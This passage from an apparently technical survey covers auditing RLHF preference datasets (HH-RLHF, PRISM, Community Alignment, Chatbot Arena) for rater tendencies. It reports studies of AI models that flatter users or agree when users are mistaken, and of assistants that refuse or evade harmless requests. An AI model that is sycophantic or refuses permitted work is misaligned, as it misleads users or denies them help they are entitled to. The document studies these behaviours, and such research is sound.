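Timestamps and rater IDs together let an auditor see whether a rater's choices drifted. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained strain, for example from reading about abuse or self-harm, come to prefer responses that offer immediate and unconditional validation. An auditor could check whether a rater chose such responses more often after a run of distressing prompts. Without rater IDs, the auditor could see only a shift across the whole pool of raters, which might just reflect a change in who was working.

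The hypothesis is plausible but has little direct support so far. Most of the public evidence on strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, not from comparing responses. If the hypothesis is right, a rater's apparent taste could partly be an effect of the work.

Raters who share a vendor and a schedule might also shift their standards together over time, so the record should include each rater's team. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with 1,000 raters, in teams of 200, who each supply one label. If labels within a team have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels carry as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured the real correlation among preference raters.

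Some datasets also record how long each choice took. A quick choice often indicates a strong preference, but Kaufmann and colleagues point out that people differ in their usual speed and that some texts take longer to read. They therefore compare response times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one rater. Without rater IDs, a two-second answer could indicate a strong preference or a rater who is always fast.

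The version of the instructions matters most for over-refusal. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, attributes the evasiveness of the company's earlier assistant to crowdworkers who rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. For that paper, the researchers told the crowdworkers comparing their models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses. An auditor who pooled judgments from the two projects without knowing this might conclude that the first group of raters liked evasion and the second disliked it. In HH-RLHF, the researchers told red-teamers to pick the *more* harmful response, so the raw choices mean the opposite of what a reader would assume.

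Finally, the model that wrote the candidate responses (the response generator) limits which preferences the labels can express. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, use the term "measurable preferences" for the features that vary within a dataset's pairs of responses. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about values, but PRISM's responses came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from a single model prompted for a diverse set. Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's pairs often differ in whether the model engages with the question or declines to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in content, such as practical steps versus advice about mindset. PRISM is therefore more promising for studying refusals, even though it has fewer labels per rater.

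An experiment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* shows how much the choice of candidate responses can matter. The researchers had an AI judge pick whichever response better fit a chosen set of values, such as traditional ones, and varied only how the candidates were produced. When the candidates were independent samples, tuning on the judge's choices barely moved the model toward those values, even with PRISM's original responses from 21 models. When the researchers asked one model for deliberately contrasting candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the original model in around 70–90% of comparisons. The judge's preference was equally consistent in both cases, but it had few chances to affect the choice between independent samples. A human rater's taste for flattery could likewise go undetected if the candidates seldom differ in how flattering they are.

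The model that generates the responses can also change while the pool of raters changes. Bai and colleagues began with responses from an early model, then used a preference model to select responses, and finally used RLHF-tuned models, which they updated about once a week. The mix of crowdworkers changed over the same period. If raters who joined late seem to favor a different style, the reason may be that they compared better responses.

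### What the well-known datasets record

The table below lists the most important of these records for eight datasets. OpenAI's 2020 summarization feedback consists of comparisons between summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. DICES contains safety ratings of whole chatbot conversations instead of choices between two responses.

| Dataset | Rater IDs | Raters per item | Who wrote the prompts | Where the responses came from |
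|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | No | 1 | The rater | Successive Anthropic models |
| HelpSteer2 | No | 3 to 5, of whom 3 kept | Mostly ChatGPT users | NVIDIA models, Mixtral and human writers |
| MultiPref | Yes | 4 | Existing prompt collections | Open and commercial models |
| Community Alignment | Yes | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts | The researchers and the rater | One model asked for diverse responses |
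| PRISM | Yes | 1 | The rater | 21 models |
| OpenAI summarization feedback | Yes | 1 or more | Mostly Reddit users | Several OpenAI models and human writers |
| Chatbot Arena | In some releases | 1 | The rater | Many models |
| DICES | Yes | Dozens or more | Other people | A chatbot |

Whether Chatbot Arena votes can be traced to individual raters depends on the release. A 2023 release of 33,000 votes includes anonymized user IDs and timestamps, but the set of 57,477 votes in the ranking study described earlier has no user IDs.

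MultiPref and Community Alignment are the best starting points for comparing raters, because they include rater IDs and have items judged by more than one rater. DICES has far more raters per item and could help show who considers a conversation unsafe, but a rating of one conversation doesn't show whether the rater would have preferred a refusal to a helpful answer. The public version of HH-RLHF is among the least suitable datasets, although it would otherwise be a good candidate because a small share of its raters produced much of the data.

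### Annotation position as a stand-in for identity

Researchers sometimes try to work around missing rater IDs. NVIDIA later released the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, still without IDs. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) treated a rating's position in each item's list as if it identified the rater, so all first ratings counted as one person's, all second ratings as another's, and so on.

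Their method infers a "true" preference for each pair and estimates how reliably each supposed rater matches it. It then uses these estimates to choose the labels and to give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and DPO, the method raised the length-adjusted win rate against a GPT-4 model about as much when it used positions as when it used real rater IDs. The rate rose from 28.8% to 31.8% on HelpSteer2, where it used positions, and from 35.6% to 38.3% on MultiPref, which has real IDs.

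The six positions don't correspond to six people. Huang, Zong and colleagues describe the data as coming from 6 annotators, but Wang and colleagues hired about 1,000 raters. If ratings were assigned to positions at random and every rater did the same amount of work, a single rater who always chose flattery would change each position's rate of flattering choices by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The positions differ in estimated reliability, which ranges from 0.479 to 0.699. The first three also have higher average scores, and the fourth and fifth show larger gaps between the two responses. But the collection procedure could produce these differences even if all raters were alike, because Wang and colleagues brought in a fourth and fifth rater only when the first three disagreed. If the positions follow the order of recruitment, which neither paper states, the later ones contain only contested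 items, and their reliability scores partly measure how hard those items were. The sixth position is harder to explain, since Wang and colleagues report using at most five raters per item.

Knowing which items are contested can improve training, whoever rated them. The method classified 32% of HelpSteer2 pairs as ties and left them out, compared with 12% when all ratings counted equally, and some of the gain may come from this. Shuffling the ratings within each item and rerunning the method could test this. If the gain remained, it would not depend on any information about raters in the ratings' positions.

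Huang, Zong and colleagues say the stand-ins are "not intended to recover the true annotator identities". If an auditor found that ratings in the fourth position favored flattering responses, the finding would describe a position in the file that different people filled for different items.

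## Measuring the behavior in the labels

Before looking for individual raters who favor a behavior such as flattery or needless caution, an auditor should check whether the labels as a whole favor it. To do this, the auditor scores each preference pair for the behavior and tests whether the score predicts which response raters chose. Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as the behavior.

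### From a behavior to a number

A common coding compares the two responses in a pair. Let $f$ be +1 if the first response shows the behavior more, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. The mixed pairs are those where $f$ is not zero. A logistic regression then relates $f$ to the raters' choices:

$$\Pr(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta f + \gamma x)$$

Here $x$ is some other difference between the responses, such as length, and $\alpha$ measures any tendency to pick whichever response comes first. If $\alpha$ is zero and the responses have the same length, raters choose the one showing the behavior with probability $\sigma(\beta)$, which is 56% when $\beta$ is 0.24. The estimate describes the pool of raters and doesn't measure how much individuals differ.

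For sycophancy, an auditor can rarely determine the value of $f$ from the response alone, since praise for a business plan, for example, may be flattery or a fair assessment. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, remove the user's opinion from the prompt, generate new responses, and have a grader judge whether the substance changes. This is probably the cleanest test, but it requires the model that wrote the original responses, and outsiders don't have the internal Anthropic models behind HH-RLHF, for instance. With existing labels, an auditor usually has to ask a person or a language model to read the conversation and judge whether the response is sycophantic.

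People agree only moderately on whether a response is sycophantic. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts a response as sycophantic if the user gave a cue about what they wanted to hear, the response shifted toward it, and the response got worse as a result. Three people applied this rubric to 48 conversations. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.67 for the final verdict and 0.46 for whether the user had given a cue.

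Definitions also differ in scope. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measures what it calls social sycophancy by checking whether a response validates the user's emotions, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's premise. A warm reply that gives accurate advice would count as validating under this scheme but not as sycophantic under the three-condition rubric.

Random coding errors make a preference look weaker than it is. If raters choose the sycophantic response in 60% of mixed pairs, but the coder gets the direction wrong in 20% of them, the measured rate is $0.8 \times 60 + 0.2 \times 40 = 56\%$. Systematic errors are worse because a coder who mistakes politeness for sycophancy, for example, will measure raters' preference for politeness instead.

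### Naming the features in advance

The best-known evidence that labels reward sycophancy comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the responses on 24 features, including truthfulness, politeness, and agreement with the user's beliefs and preferences. They coded each comparison as −1, 0 or +1 and put all the features into one regression:

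$$\Pr(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \beta_i f_i\Big)$$

Each coefficient had a prior centered on zero, so a feature with little evidence would get a coefficient near zero. The model predicted 71.3% of choices correctly on held-out pairs, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. The list of features therefore seems to cover most of what a reward model could learn from these labels.

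No feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's views consistently had one of the largest effects, including when the researchers left out parts of the data or dropped other features. In some of these checks, an authoritative tone had a larger effect.

The result is limited evidence of sycophancy because it shows that raters somewhat favored agreement with the user, but not that they favored it when the user was mistaken. Matching the user's views includes agreeing with true beliefs and respecting genuine preferences. The regression also includes truthfulness, but it gives agreement the same coefficient whether the user is right or wrong. A lesser problem is that the reported effect combines two features, which gives it an advantage in a ranking against single features. The researchers had asked separately about views the user stated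 and views the user implied, but they combined the two effects because the estimates were hard to separate.

Sharma and colleagues also collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space. They paired a persuasive response endorsing each misconception with one that corrected it and explained why it was wrong. Five crowdworkers judged each pair without internet access. They mostly preferred the corrections, but less reliably when the misconception was more plausible.

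The crowdworkers were not the users who had stated the misconceptions, so the experiment mainly measures whether people can recognize a well-argued falsehood. Someone who fails to recognize one may have no preference for flattery. The researchers also made the test deliberately hard by using a reward model to pick each sycophantic response from 4,096 attempts.

### Letting the data suggest the features

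A list of features made in advance can't include a preference nobody thought of. Movva and colleagues developed a method called WIMHF that finds the features first and names them afterwards.

The method starts by converting each response in a pair into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracting one embedding from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then represents this difference with 32 features, only about four of which are active for each pair. The sign of a feature's value shows which response has more of that feature.

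Next, a language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second model judges 300 other pairs using only the description. Movva and colleagues keep the feature if these judgments correlate significantly with its actual values.

The last step is a regression for each feature, with $z_j$ as its value and $\ell$ as the difference in word count:

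$$\Pr(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

The researchers convert $\beta_j$ into a change in win rate. This is a response's predicted win rate when only it has the feature, minus its predicted win rate when only its rival has it, at the same difference in length. A change of −31 points corresponds to winning roughly 35% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second. The same regression can also give each rater a separate slope.

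On seven datasets, the features captured on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In a sample of raters' written explanations from Community Alignment, at least one active feature related to the stated reason in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

The method is much less useful for sycophancy. None of the features it found is described as agreeing with a mistaken user. The closest are giving an unequivocal yes in PRISM (a change of +3 points) and answering on Reddit without redirecting, deferring or challenging the premise (+1 point).

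There are two likely reasons. The embeddings cover only the responses, but agreement depends on what the user said as well. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, where it is clearest when a user is wrong. In HH-RLHF, where sycophancy has been studied most, the features captured only 30% of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

Combining the two approaches makes sense for a trace. Discovery can turn up preferences to investigate, and the auditor can then settle on a definition and code it directly. Movva and colleagues did something similar to compare datasets, picking a dozen discovered features and having a language model code each one on 10,000 pairs per dataset. Some preferences changed direction between datasets. For example, flippant jokes made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely to win in HH-RLHF.

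### Agreement when the user is wrong

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) address the main weakness of the earlier evidence by coding whether agreement was warranted. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

A language model grader gave every claim one of seven validity labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, value-based or unverifiable. It then scored how far each response sided with the user, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation. A response counted as inappropriate agreement if it failed to challenge a claim that needed correcting. On 299 examples, the grader's verdict matched the majority of three human coders 92% of the time.

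The main measure is the win–loss margin, which is how often the preferred response was the more validating one minus how often it was the less validating one. The margin was +10.6 points in HH-RLHF, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena and +1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common outcome in all three datasets.

Ties shrink the margin even when raters have a clear preference, and they have little effect on how a reward model scores agreement. The next table therefore leaves them out. It shows how often raters chose the more validating response when the two differed, and how often they chose the response that agreed inappropriately when only one did.

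| Dataset | Ties on validation | Chose the more validating response | Pairs with one inappropriate agreement | Chose that response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 40% | 59% | 15% | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | 52% | 59% | 20% | 55% |
| Community Alignment | 70% | 52% | 13% | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for validation is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. The data mostly support this, but a weak preference can still matter after tuning. In the earlier worked example, a 54% preference for agreement made a tuned model clearly more sycophantic, and the figures for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena are slightly higher. However, real reward models also respond to many other features, so they may not produce the same result.

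The average also hides large differences between kinds of claims. When Chatbot Arena users made invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, the margin in favor of validation was +23.4 points, larger than the +14.2 for valid factual claims. This is the study's strongest sign of sycophantic preferences, and it doesn't fit the idea that raters mainly reward agreement where it is deserved. In Community Alignment, however, the margin for the same kind of invalid claim was −2.3. These figures may also be imprecise, because the researchers report any category with more than 100 comparisons, and near that minimum the margin of error would be about 13 points.

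The margin also depended on whether the user seemed open to criticism. In Chatbot Arena, the margin for valid claims was +21.8 when the user seemed to want validation and +13.4 when they invited criticism. For invalid claims from users who invited criticism, it was −3.5, so voters slightly favored the less validating response. Chatbot Arena voters judge replies to their own prompts, so the difference may arise partly because people who don't want correction vote against it. Confirming that would require rater IDs and votes from other people on the same pairs, which the dataset lacks.

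Some of the preference for validation is a dislike of bad corrections. When exactly one response strongly challenged a valid claim, raters chose that response only about a quarter of the time in Chatbot Arena and about 40% of the time in HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. Rejecting those responses is reasonable, but it raises the overall margin in favor of validation, and a reward model trained on these choices could learn that contradicting users is bad in general.

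Raters in Community Alignment chose among four responses, and the chosen one was uniquely the most validating only 5.3% of the time. This low figure doesn't necessarily show a strong aversion to validation, because ties were common and few sets may have had a single most validating response. If about a fifth of the sets had one, raters with no preference would produce the same figure. The results suggest that raters were indifferent to validation overall but mildly penalized it in some categories.

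The choice of grader changes the measured rates, but all three graders found a positive overall margin in every dataset. The main grader, Gemini 3 Flash, flagged 42% of responses from HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena as inappropriate agreement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31%. When judging which response in a pair was more validating, with ties allowed, any two graders agreed only 54–61% of the time. The grading is adequate for claims about a whole dataset, but a claim about one rater with a few dozen mixed pairs would need more reliable coding.

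### Refusals of harmful and harmless requests

Refusal is easier to code than sycophancy. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a response as a refusal if it declines the central request, openly or not, and as a non-refusal if it attempts the task, even with warnings. In a check on 50 responses, a panel of automated judges matched the human majority on 45. The panel coded the other five as refusals and most of the human coders did not, so automated coding may somewhat overcount refusals.

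Partial refusals are harder to classify. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts a response as an indirect refusal if it offers alternatives without answering the question. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a severity scale from 1 to 5, on which hedged or incomplete help scores 2 and a clear refusal with little explanation scores 3. A scale like this can show a preference for caution even when neither response refuses outright.

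To measure over-refusal, an auditor also has to code the request. The instructions in *WildReward* (2026), a study of real user conversations, have a language model decide first whether the assistant refused and then whether the request was harmful. With $h=1$ for a harmful request and $h=0$ for a harmless one, the regression becomes

$$\Pr(\text{first response chosen}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_1 f h + \beta_2 f (1-h) + \gamma x\big)$$

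where $f$ is +1 if only the first response refuses and −1 if only the second does. A taste for over-refusal would appear as a positive $\beta_2$.

Failing to separate harmful requests from harmless ones can reverse the conclusion. Suppose 90% of the pairs containing a refusal involve harmful requests, and raters choose the refusal in 70% of those pairs but in only 20% of the pairs with harmless requests. Overall, they choose the refusal 65% of the time, which would make them look overcautious even though they usually reject refusals of harmless requests.

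Movva and colleagues' method found strong preferences about refusal in several datasets. The table includes PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for safety training.

| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Fulfills a harmful request | −34 points |
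| PRISM | Gives an informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgment | +44 points |

The first three figures mainly concern harmful requests. In the Chatbot Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found mostly proper refusals of toxic requests, paired with responses that complied. Relabeling such pairs also made a reward model trained on them safer. The −31 points is therefore better evidence that voters wanted unsafe content than that they objected to overcautious models.

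Even there, the boundary between unsafe and harmless requests is debatable. One of the examples is a request for a darkly comic interview with a plane-crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. Movva and colleagues group it with the unsafe requests, but another auditor could reasonably call it harmless fiction and count the refusal as overcautious.

The feature's name is also only approximate. The feature was active in 16% of Chatbot Arena pairs, but a separate check found an explicit refusal in only 8.8%, so it must also be active for responses that hedge or deflect without refusing.

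The HH-RLHF figure partly follows from the red-teaming task, in which raters picked the more harmful response and the other one counted as preferred. It can't show how much raters would have valued safety if asked for their own preference.

PRISM comes closest to isolating over-refusal, because its raters often asked about contentious but legitimate topics such as abortion and religion. They strongly favored responses that engaged with the question. Informative answers gained 44 points, and responses that declined to express any opinion on a controversial topic lost 14. However, neither figure measures over-refusal alone, because the 44-point feature groups refusals with brief acknowledgments, and the 14-point feature measures declining to take sides, which differs from refusing to help.

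Studies in which people rate single responses also suggest that they dislike refusals. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), users were more satisfied with invented answers than with refusals, though explaining infrequent refusals raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) reports that the type of response accounted for about 22% of the variation in how ethically appropriate people found a response, while the user's intent accounted for less than 0.1%. If raters of preference pairs react similarly, many may dislike both justified and needless refusals.

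Most of this evidence suggests that raters as a whole do not want models to refuse harmless requests, and none of it supports the opposite view. Over-refusal could still come from raters who followed cautious instructions, or from models generalizing too broadly from refusals of harmful requests during training. No published analysis of these datasets appears to estimate $\beta_2$ directly.

It should be possible to measure whether a pool of raters prefers refusals of harmless requests. At the rate found in Chatbot Arena, 100,000 pairs would include about 8,800 with an explicit refusal. If a tenth of those pairs had a harmless request and exactly one response that refused, the resulting 880 pairs would be enough to estimate the pool's preference to within about 3 percentage points. But they would be spread over thousands of voters, so they would give almost no information about any one person.

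### When a preference is really for something else

Length is the most common source of false findings. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) gathers evidence from several studies that raters tend to choose longer responses and that tuning amplifies this. Suppose raters choose the longer response 65% of the time and don't care about agreement. If the agreeing response is longer in 70% of mixed pairs, they will choose the agreeing response $0.7 \times 65 + 0.3 \times 35 = 56\%$ of the time.

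That is about the size of the preference for inappropriate agreement in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. The margins that Bhattacharjee and colleagues report are raw differences, not corrected for length, so length could account for some or all of the effect. Sharma and colleagues included conciseness among their features, but not word count.

Controlling for length also has a drawback, because some behaviors change the length of a response. Most refusals are short, so a rater may have been choosing between a one-line refusal and a full page of help. With length held constant, the refusal is compared with an equally short answer instead. It is best to report the estimate both with and without the control, since a large difference would show that the conclusion depends on how length is treated.

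Purpose-built pairs avoid much of this problem. For *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), researchers rewrote responses to add one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or sycophancy, and compared people's choices with those of reward models. The reward models' preferences often differed substantially from people's, including on sycophancy, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

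When raters reject responses because they raise an irrelevant topic, it can look as if the raters dislike the topic itself. In Community Alignment, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 points, one of the largest effects Movva and colleagues found there. The raters probably weren't objecting to environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left.

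The pairs suggest a simpler explanation. The raters probably disliked getting an answer to a question they hadn't asked. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help building a first website and got advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. An auditor could test this explanation by checking whether the penalty shrinks or disappears on prompts about sustainability.

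The same mistake is possible with sycophancy. Raters may reject a response that opens with two sentences of praise before answering a simple question, because it wastes their time, but still enjoy praise when they share something they have made. A reward model could make the equivalent error and penalize mentions of sustainability even for users who ask about it.

Finally, the labels may show no preference for a behavior because the paired responses barely differ in it, but training on them can still affect the model. In the preference data for Olmo 3, Blank and colleagues found agreement with the user in 5.9% of preferred responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. A regression on agreement would have found almost no preference, or a slight one against it. Yet training on these pairs made the model much more sycophantic, as described earlier. Blank and colleagues attribute this to a signal spread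 thinly across the data, in differences between the two models that wrote the responses, rather than to visible examples of agreement.

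## Estimating what each rater favors

The average preference of a pool of raters doesn't show whether they agree, so tracing a behavior to individuals requires an estimate for each rater. The simplest estimate is a raw rate, the share of mixed pairs in which the rater chose the flattering response. Most raters judge too few mixed pairs for this rate to be reliable.

Suppose 1,000 raters each choose flattery with a probability of 52%, and each judges seven mixed pairs. By chance, about 77 of them will choose flattery in at least six of the seven. A rater with the same preference who judged several hundred mixed pairs would almost never choose flattery at that rate. A ranking by raw rates therefore tends to put the raters with the fewest labels at the top and bottom, even when all the raters have the same preference.

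### A separate coefficient for each rater

A random-slopes model extends the regression from the previous section by giving each rater their own coefficient on the behavior:

$$\Pr(\text{rater } i \text{ chooses the first response in pair } k) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_i f_k + \gamma x_k), \qquad \beta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(\beta, \tau^2)$$

As before, $f_k$ records which response shows the behavior more, $\gamma x_k$ adjusts for another difference, such as length, and $\alpha$ accounts for any habit of picking the first response.

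The coefficient $\beta_i$ measures how strongly rater $i$ favors the behavior, in log-odds. In the model, these coefficients follow a normal distribution across raters, with mean $\beta$ and standard deviation $\tau$. A rater's tendency is $\beta_i - \beta$, the difference between their coefficient and the mean.

An auditor should estimate $\tau$ before examining individual raters. If it is close to zero, the raters are nearly alike and there is no individual preference to trace. The model also needs to let the effect of $f_k$ vary by topic. Otherwise, a rater who received many poems could seem to favor flattery, as in the earlier example.

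### How much raters differ in Community Alignment

Movva and colleagues fitted this kind of model to the features that their WIMHF method found in Community Alignment. They ran a separate regression for each rater and combined the results, accounting for the uncertainty in each. Their checks used raters with at least 200 labels, so the results describe the most active people in the dataset.

Raters differed most over paragraphs versus lists, with a spread ($\tau$) of 0.42. The next most divisive feature, writing a requested draft as plain prose without an outline or template, had a $\tau$ of 0.22. Most raters preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A normal distribution with the reported mean (−0.37) and spread would put a similar share above zero, so the 18% was probably calculated from the fitted curve rather than by counting raters.

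These spreads are for a change of one standard deviation in the feature. The paragraph feature is zero in 84% of pairs, so its nonzero values are typically about 2.5 standard deviations. In a pair with such a value and responses of equal length, the average rater would choose paragraphs about 28% of the time. A rater one standard deviation above the average would choose them 53% of the time, and a rater one standard deviation below it 12% of the time.

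None of the 31 features with a reliable description is plainly sycophancy or refusal. The closest to refusal is giving practical suggestions without turning the question into an ethical, philosophical or systemic critique. It had a $\tau$ of 0.22 and a mean of +0.39, which implies that raters differed in how much they disliked the critique, but only about 4% preferred it. A focus on emotions and empathy, loosely related to validation, was among the least divisive features, with a $\tau$ of 0.08.

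Coding sycophancy directly would leave little data per rater. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found 10,964 conversations with a user claim in a sample of up to 50,000 from Community Alignment. If the sample was the full 50,000, about 15 of the median rater's 67 comparisons would include a claim. Each comparison yields three pairs of responses, and in 13% of pairs exactly one response agrees inappropriately. The median rater would therefore have about six useful pairs, and a rater with 200 comparisons would have about 17. An auditor could still estimate $\tau$, which uses data from all raters, but would learn very little about any one of them.

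Movva and colleagues split the raters randomly into halves and estimated each feature's $\tau$ separately in each half. The two rankings of features had a correlation of 0.77, so the estimates of which features divide people are fairly consistent. They also used up to 16 conversations per rater to estimate how much each rater prefers paragraphs, then used those estimates to predict the rater's choices in other conversations. This improved the area under the curve, a standard measure of prediction, by up to 1.1%. The gain is statistically significant but small, even though paragraphs are the most divisive feature in the dataset.

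### Shrinking an individual estimate

The random-slopes model pulls each rater's estimate toward the pool's average, most strongly for raters with little data. This is called shrinkage. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), which introduces a dataset of mental healthcare questions, uses a Bradley-Terry model with annotator-specific parameters for the same reason, smoothing the labels to reduce overfitting while keeping important differences between annotators.

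As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a rater chose agreement in 28 of 40 mixed pairs, or 70%. The pool chose it 52% of the time, and $\tau$ is 0.3. The log-odds are 0.85 for the rater and 0.08 for the pool. The sampling variance of the rater's log-odds, $V$, is about $1/(40 \times 0.7 \times 0.3) = 0.12$. The weight on the rater's own data is

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V} = \frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.12} = 0.43$$

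The shrunken estimate is $0.08 + 0.43 \times (0.85 - 0.08) = 0.41$, which corresponds to a rate of about 60%. The 95% interval, about 49% to 70%, includes the pool's rate, so this could be an ordinary rater whose choices were lopsided by chance.

For a rater with the same raw rate of 70% but only 10 mixed pairs, the estimate would shrink to 55%. With 400 pairs, it would shrink only to 68%. The estimate also depends on $\tau$. If raters in this pool differed much more, with a $\tau$ of 1, the estimate for the rater with 40 pairs would be 68%, because an unusual rater would then be a more plausible explanation for the 70% rate than luck.

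Shrinkage makes it less likely that a rater is wrongly identified as an outlier, but it can hide a real outlier who gave few labels. This is a particular risk when most raters are alike and a handful are very different, because a normal distribution describes such a pool badly. Models that infer separate groups, the subject of the next section, may fit it better.

### How identical raters produce suspects

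An auditor who tests 200 raters one at a time for a difference from the pool, at the 5% significance level, should expect to flag about ten even if all 200 are identical. The rater who chose agreement in 28 of 40 mixed pairs would be flagged. But if all 200 raters judged 40 such pairs and each chose agreement with a probability of 52%, about three would choose it 28 times or more by chance.

A common correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Under this rule, we would flag a rater for favoring agreement only if they chose it at least 33 times out of 40. This makes false accusations rare, but it also makes correct ones rare, since a rater whose true rate of choosing agreement is 70% would reach 33 only about 6% of the time. More data helps much more. With 400 mixed pairs per rater, the threshold falls to about 61%, and the same rater would almost always pass it.

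If collecting 400 mixed pairs from every rater costs too much, the auditor can collect new labels from only the raters flagged in the first round and test them again. In a pool of 200 identical raters, about ten would fail the first test, but at least one of them would fail again in the same direction in only about one audit in five. The second test has to use pairs that weren't in the first. Flags built from influence scores have the same problem, which a later section covers.

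### Generous, careless and recognizable raters

Other methods estimate something different about each rater, and an auditor could easily mistake the results for a taste for flattery.

Raters differ in how they use a rating scale. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters scored the same outputs, and their average scores were 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. If an auditor compared only the scores these raters gave to flattering responses, the second rater would seem to favor flattery most, but that person may give high scores to everything.

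Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, corrects for such differences with the equation

$$s = a_i\,\hat r + c_i + \varepsilon$$

where $s$ is the rater's score for a response, $\hat r$ is a shared reward model's score, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The offset $c_i$ shows how generous the rater is, and the slope $a_i$ shows how much their scores spread out as quality changes. Raj shrinks both toward the average with the same weighting formula as above.

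Among 1,394 PRISM raters, fitting each rater with shrinkage reduced the typical error in predicting a score from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale, or 8.6%. Separate fits without shrinkage reduced it to 23.7. Most of the gain came from the offset, and correcting only that reduced the error by 7.5%. With about three ratings per person, shrinkage made predictions worse than using the average rater's values, but it helped from five ratings onward. Fits without shrinkage needed 20 ratings to match the average rater's values. Even with shrinkage, predictions got worse for 28.1% of raters, and Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters when unusual views matter.

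These corrections can't show which of two responses a rater prefers. Adding ten points to all of a person's scores, or doubling them, leaves their favorite unchanged. Raj proves this for any positive slope, and the accuracy on preference pairs was 68.34% both with and without shrinkage. To measure how much each rater favors flattery from their ratings, an auditor would have to add $f$ to the equation and estimate each rater's coefficient on it. The method also needs fine-grained ratings. On MultiPref, where people graded their preferences on a coarser scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement, but the actual one was 0.5%.

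Carelessness is another possible explanation for an unusual record. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users responses from a stronger and a weaker model and estimating how attentive each user is from their choices. If an attentive population would prefer the stronger model's response with probability $p$, user $j$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

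where $\eta_j$ is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for coin-flipping to 1 for full attention. If $p$ is 80% and a user picks the stronger model 65% of the time, their attentiveness is 0.5. The algorithm alternates between estimating how attentiveness varies across the population and updating its estimate for each user.

Choices alone can't determine both $\eta_j$ and $p$. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with a $p$ of 60%, or barely attentive ($\eta_j = 0.2$) with a $p$ of 100%. Cai and Li separate the two in their main analysis by assuming that the average of $p$ is known and the same for every user. But if the weaker model is also the more flattering one, a careful user who enjoys flattery may choose each model half the time, and the method would score that user as completely inattentive. Filtering by attentiveness could then remove the people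 the auditor wants to study.

Filtering helped in Cai and Li's experiments. In one, keeping the 80% of users who seemed most attentive raised the tuned model's win rate over its starting point from 63% to 67%. However, the users were simulated. They followed a reward model's choices when attentive and chose at random otherwise, so none had unusual preferences.

Attentiveness still matters when measuring tendencies, because a careless rater can appear to favor flattery. A rater who chooses at random picks flattery in 50% of mixed pairs. If the pool picks it in 30%, that rater is 0.85 above the pool in log-odds. An auditor should check whether a flagged rater also ignores clear differences in quality. A rater who reliably rejects nonsense but picks flattery half the time is more likely to have a real preference.

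People can also have a recognizable style. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied four annotators who judged whether one sentence followed from another and explained their answers. After the researchers reduced the influence of the sentences, a classifier identified the annotator from one label and explanation 57.3% of the time, compared with 25% by guessing. Accuracy rose to 96.4% when the classifier used the average of 50 labels and explanations from the same annotator. The test items were not in the training data, so the pattern was tied to the annotator rather than to particular sentences.

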